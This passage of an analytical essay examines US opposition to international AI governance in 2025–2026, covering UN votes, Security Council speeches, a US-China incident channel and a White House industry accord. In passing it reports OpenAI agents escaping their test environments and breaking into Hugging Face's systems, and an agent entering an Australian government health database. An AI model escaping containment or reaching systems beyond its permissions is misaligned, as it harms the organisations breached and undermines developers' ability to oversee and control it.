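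The Biden administration had also resisted new UN institutions for AI, Lynch reported, though its diplomats kept negotiating, unlike Trump's. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism*, published in the week of the speech, argued that effective global governance was remote partly because Trump rejected the whole idea. But the UN would probably not have acquired strong powers over AI under either president.

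### Disasters, weapons and future agreements

Axios warned that if AI caused disasters, the United States might not be part of global agreements on how to deal with them. It also noted that companies working across borders would face different rules and compliance costs in different places. Kratsios did not rule out agreements between governments, and Washington could still join one after a disaster. Other countries would have a strong reason to let it in, because an agreement without the leading American developers would miss many of the systems most likely to cause serious harm.

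This reply is weaker for emergencies that develop quickly. Governments would need to know in advance whom to call, what information to share and which measures they were prepared to take, because all of that is hard to negotiate during a crisis. The point about companies' costs also weakens Kratsios's argument. If the worry is overregulation, dozens of incompatible national laws could burden companies more than one modest common standard, and making national rules compatible was one of the Dialogue's stated goals.

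The Arms Control Association contrasted Kratsios with South Korea's President Lee and the British deputy prime minister, David Lammy, who both wanted formal measures to control military AI. It said Kratsios rejected any international oversight of it. He did not single out military AI, but the inference is reasonable because he was speaking in a debate about international security and rejected "all efforts" by international bodies.

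The United States had led a voluntary political declaration on military AI, and Canada and Israel cited their support for it at the final sitting. A defender of Kratsios's position could point to it as evidence that states can restrain one another without an overseer, but it does little about governments that refuse to join or ignore what they signed. If Asif's account of the May conflict is correct, dangerous uses of AI had already begun between two nuclear powers.

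### Whether the UN could make rules that work

The best argument for the American position may be that the UN is bad at this kind of work. CSIS criticized the speech but also questioned whether the UN was the ideal place for substantial action on AI. It described the resolution behind the Dialogue as a "minimum common denominator" compromise, which showed how much governments still disagreed on substance. Nearly 200 governments with opposed interests can usually agree only on vague language, and AI can change considerably between annual meetings.

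Smaller groups of countries had made more progress. The Group of Seven had a code of conduct, and the Council of Europe had produced a binding convention on AI and human rights. Switzerland, Lithuania, Georgia and Canada praised the convention during the debate. But the code is voluntary, the convention binds only the states that ratify it, and most of the 118 countries in the UN's count had no part in either.

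Doubts about the UN therefore support only part of what Kratsios said. They are a reason to use the UN for evidence and discussion and to negotiate rules among fewer countries, perhaps starting with those that build the most capable systems. They do not justify keeping every international body out of AI governance, and smaller groups may also need their own institutions to check that members comply.

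## United States policy after the speech, October 2025 to December 2026

In the fourteen months after Kratsios's speech, the United States voted against the UN's Scientific Panel, joined a voluntary summit declaration and agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents. The narrow reading of the speech, that Washington rejected only orders from international bodies, explains the declaration and the agreement with China but not the vote against the panel. The administration seems to have objected mainly to settling questions about AI at the UN, and much less to arrangements it made directly with other governments.

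### Votes at the UN and a declaration in New Delhi

In November 2025 the General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5. The United States voted against it, after supporting similar texts in 2023 and 2024. The resolution imposed no obligations, but it encouraged work that could lead to a treaty, so a government that opposed only binding rules might still have voted against it.

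On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members whom Guterres had recommended for the Scientific Panel. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, said that the Panel went beyond the UN's mandate and competence and that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. She also criticized how the UN had chosen the members.

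The United States had let the Assembly create the Panel six months earlier, and the Panel's powers had not grown since. The complaint about selection is more reasonable, because a government can accept a body and dislike the people on it. But Lovelace questioned whether the UN should be doing this work at all, so by February Washington was opposing even a UN body that only studied AI.

Eight days later, Kratsios told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He did not repeat the phrase "centralized control" from his 2025 speech, so the rejection sounded broader. Yet the United States joined more than 80 other countries, including China, in endorsing the summit's declaration, after refusing to sign the Paris declaration a year earlier. The New Delhi text was general and its initiatives were voluntary, so endorsing it committed the United States to very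 little. The endorsement suggests that Kratsios did not count a voluntary statement of principles as global governance, at least when the UN had not organised it.

### Opportunity abroad and control at home, June 2026

On 25 June 2026 the administration offered other countries an alternative, a Declaration on AI Opportunity. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state responsible for economic growth, unveiled it in Washington at the second summit of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), Helberg said governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than primarily through restriction.

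Helberg also argued against "digital sovereignty", the belief that a country should build and control every layer of its technology. He preferred "innovation sovereignty", which he defined as the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. He had a point about cost, since few countries could afford to duplicate the whole supply chain for advanced AI. But his definition leaves out dependence on foreigners for the systems that run a country's hospitals or army, which can persist even if the country contributes to breakthroughs.

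That dependence was visible on the day he spoke. On 12 June the US Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it did not let them return until 1 July. Rasser (2026) notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, for neither technical nor business reasons. Foreign users lost access because of a decision in which their governments had no say. Anyone considering an American full-stack package would have had good reason to ask whether the same could happen to them.

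An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Nine months after Kratsios warned the Security Council that overregulation leads to centralization, his government was deciding when the most capable American models could reach the public. That is consistent with his warning if he objected only to international control.

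The UN continued its work on AI governance despite US opposition. The co-chairs of its Scientific Panel, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented the panel's preliminary report ahead of the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to a UN transcript.

### Trump at the General Assembly

Several AI systems got out of their developers' control over the summer. In July, agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly.

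*Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that President Trump responded on social media by calling the existential threat a "hoax" and saying that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president. He added that his administration already had tremendous "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. So he accepted that government should have power over these companies, but thought American power was enough.

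In his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Trump called plans for international control of AI a "globalist scheme" and said his country "totally rejects" them, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). A year earlier, he had hoped that the UN could play a constructive role in his project to use AI to verify the ban on biological weapons. This time he compared people who warned about AI to those who had warned about global warming. He promised to encourage the technology and "not rein it in", though he also said the United States would watch it closely.

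In the same day's debate, Guterres asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted every region to develop its own computing power and language models, and to be able to audit the systems it used. His proposal was close to the digital sovereignty that Helberg had advised against in June. Roytburg reports that leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had already called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, without the support of the United States or China.

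### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

France, which held the Council's presidency, convened a ministerial briefing on AI the next day. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that the Council should be involved because AI gives more people access to expertise they could use for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons.

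Bengio, who had briefed the Council in 2025 on the possibility of losing control of AI, could now point to the summer's incidents. He said AI agents had taken actions "that would be crimes if committed by a human". He rejected the companies' claim that competition left them no choice: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He called for licensing of the most advanced AI. He also wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

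Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for common international standards for measuring what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are. He also wanted fast incident reporting and secure channels for governments and technical experts to warn one another. "The most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone," he said, as quoted in Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

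Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for ways to evaluate models and verify that states were keeping their commitments, and for shared tests for misuse and loss of control, with a notification system for serious incidents.

Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, was more sceptical of alarm and warned against fear-based narratives. He wanted more open-source AI so that a few companies or countries would not hold all the power. But he also suggested that companies should have to share complete records of what their agents do.

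The chief executives had commercial interests at stake. Common standards can suit large companies that can afford to comply, and ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models in the week after their calls to slow down. Their support for standards is still awkward for the administration, because Kratsios had presented international governance as a threat to American innovators, and two of the most successful were now asking for some.

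Altman, Amodei and Bengio asked for less than the phrase "globalist scheme" suggests. None of the proposals that Xinhua attributes to Altman or Amodei requires a world regulator, and governments could carry out most of them by agreement. The ban Amodei proposed on AI-designed biological weapons resembles Trump's 2025 project. Bengio's licensing proposal would centralize control if an international body issued the licences, but national governments could issue them instead.

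### "Drift toward global governance"

Kratsios again spoke for the United States. According to Borenstein and Peltz's *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (2026), he said AI's capabilities were growing rapidly, but that this was no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". He told allies and partners that the United States wanted them to share in the benefits. The Russian state outlet RT's *Советник Трампа выступил против глобального контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that he also said the United States was taking measures to develop AI safely and was committed to diplomacy and dialogue.

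The United States then said that international dialogue, "in this forum and in others", could not "be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the US Mission's text.

In 2025 Kratsios had rejected efforts to "assert" control and governance. "Drift" instead describes a gradual change that may happen without anyone intending it. Under this wording, a discussion can be objectionable because of where it might lead, even if it has produced no rules. The phrase "in this forum and in others" extends the warning beyond the Security Council, presumably to the Global Dialogue.

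The new wording was also friendlier in that Kratsios explicitly accepted international dialogue about AI, which he had not mentioned in 2025. Together the two changes fit the position between the narrow and broad readings quite well, which is that governments may discuss AI but should not make common rules for it. But dialogue about safety is worth much less if it cannot end in agreement. Two governments that discuss how to test a dangerous model will eventually want to use the same test, and a shared test is a small piece of global governance in the ordinary sense.

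### How the other members answered

Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the companies were right that governments could not rely on them to prevent disaster. Britain planned to seek a single set of global safety standards when it took over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the beginning of the atomic age and said the international community must now regulate AI.

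China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against major powers using their lead in AI to pursue "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). He wanted more cooperation on open-source AI and public oversight of technology companies. This continued China's 2025 appeal to countries without advanced AI of their own. But China had also stayed out of the European-led call for binding measures, so it did not support every set of rules that others proposed.

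Russia again came closer to the American position than most. Its deputy ambassador said that people must keep control over AI but that each state should set its own controls, according to the Chinese-language report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). He wanted any dialogue to be between governments and based on consensus, which would give every participant something like a veto.

### An incident channel with China

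On 26 September, three days after the Council meeting, the United States and China said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Xi Jinping had been in Washington for a three-day summit. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two governments also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. The talks were to cover the risks and benefits of advanced AI, and the White House named them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China agree on AI incident channel amid push for 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

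The announced terms included few details, and China's statement was only a page long, according to Wu. For the channel to work in an emergency, both sides would need to know which incidents to report, how quickly, and how much to reveal about systems they regard as military secrets. Bengio had asked the Council for a common definition of AI incidents for a similar reason. Even so, the channel could be very valuable just by letting each government ask whether an attack by an AI agent was deliberate before retaliating.

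The agreement is the best evidence for a narrow reading of Kratsios's 2025 speech, in which the administration objected to international bodies taking charge of AI but not to coordinating with other governments on its risks. Altman and Amodei had both asked the Council for incident reporting between countries, and within days the administration agreed to a version of it with its main rival. The administration also evidently took some AI risks more seriously than Trump's talk of a hoax implied.

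But a channel between two countries does little for the others. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics. Australia and every other country that such an agent might reach would each need their own arrangement with Washington or OpenAI.

### The White House accord and the charge of isolation

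On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX as the six that agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, but the deadlines and auditors make them easier to check than a general promise of safety.

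The accord also matters outside the United States, because companies that adopt American standards for their internal controls will probably apply them to models they sell everywhere. Other countries may end up subject to rules that the US government and six companies wrote. Those rules might be good, but a foreign government that wanted stricter ones would have to persuade the companies or regulate them itself.

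Gold (2026) wrote on 25 September, in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, that the White House and its allies were "lonely" in wanting American AI development to accelerate without government ground rules, and that even Xi sounded different. This was fair as a description of tone. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in that year's general debate, with control and accountability among the main concerns, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The leaders of the American AI industry had also contradicted their president at the UN.

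The United States was less isolated on substance. Russia also wanted national control, China did not back the call for binding measures, and just over 20 leaders represent a small fraction of the UN's membership. The accord came four days after Gold's article and set at least some ground rules.

The administration argued that AI would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution", in Trump's words, and that the United States was well ahead of China and should not give up the lead. Helberg added that allies would gain more by sharing in American technology than by restricting it. The strongest version of this case would also include Washington's actions in 2026. It took two models offline in June, reached an understanding with China in three days of talks and set deadlines for auditors by the end of the year, while the UN's first Dialogue could only end in a summary. A government that can act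 in days would be very useful if dangerous AI arrived quickly.

But the speed depends on one administration's judgement, and the president who could halt a model had called the most serious risk a hoax. Other countries would bear much of the damage from an American mistake, which is their main reason to want standards that do not depend on who is in the White House.

### The Paris Call and Guterres's deadline

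On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

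Washington had accepted similar measures elsewhere, including outside auditors in its own accord and an incident channel with China, so the content of the Paris Call seems an unlikely reason for staying out. The administration may have thought that signing would encourage the drift Kratsios had warned about. The American absence was not unusual, since only six governments signed. It also had limited practical effect, because three of the leading American companies had signed.

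On 23 November, Guterres asked for much more, calling on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He had put the same idea to the General Assembly in September, without a deadline. Trump had in effect already refused it in his speech of 22 September, because independent international oversight is close to what he meant by a globalist scheme.

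The Assembly could adopt such a framework over American objections, as it had appointed the Scientific Panel. But overseers would need access to unreleased models, computing records and staff, most of them in the United States, and an Assembly recommendation could not compel American companies to provide it. The companies might give outsiders access voluntarily, as OpenAI and Anthropic had partly promised to do in Paris. Otherwise, Guterres's overseers would need the cooperation of the US government, which had voted against the UN studying AI.
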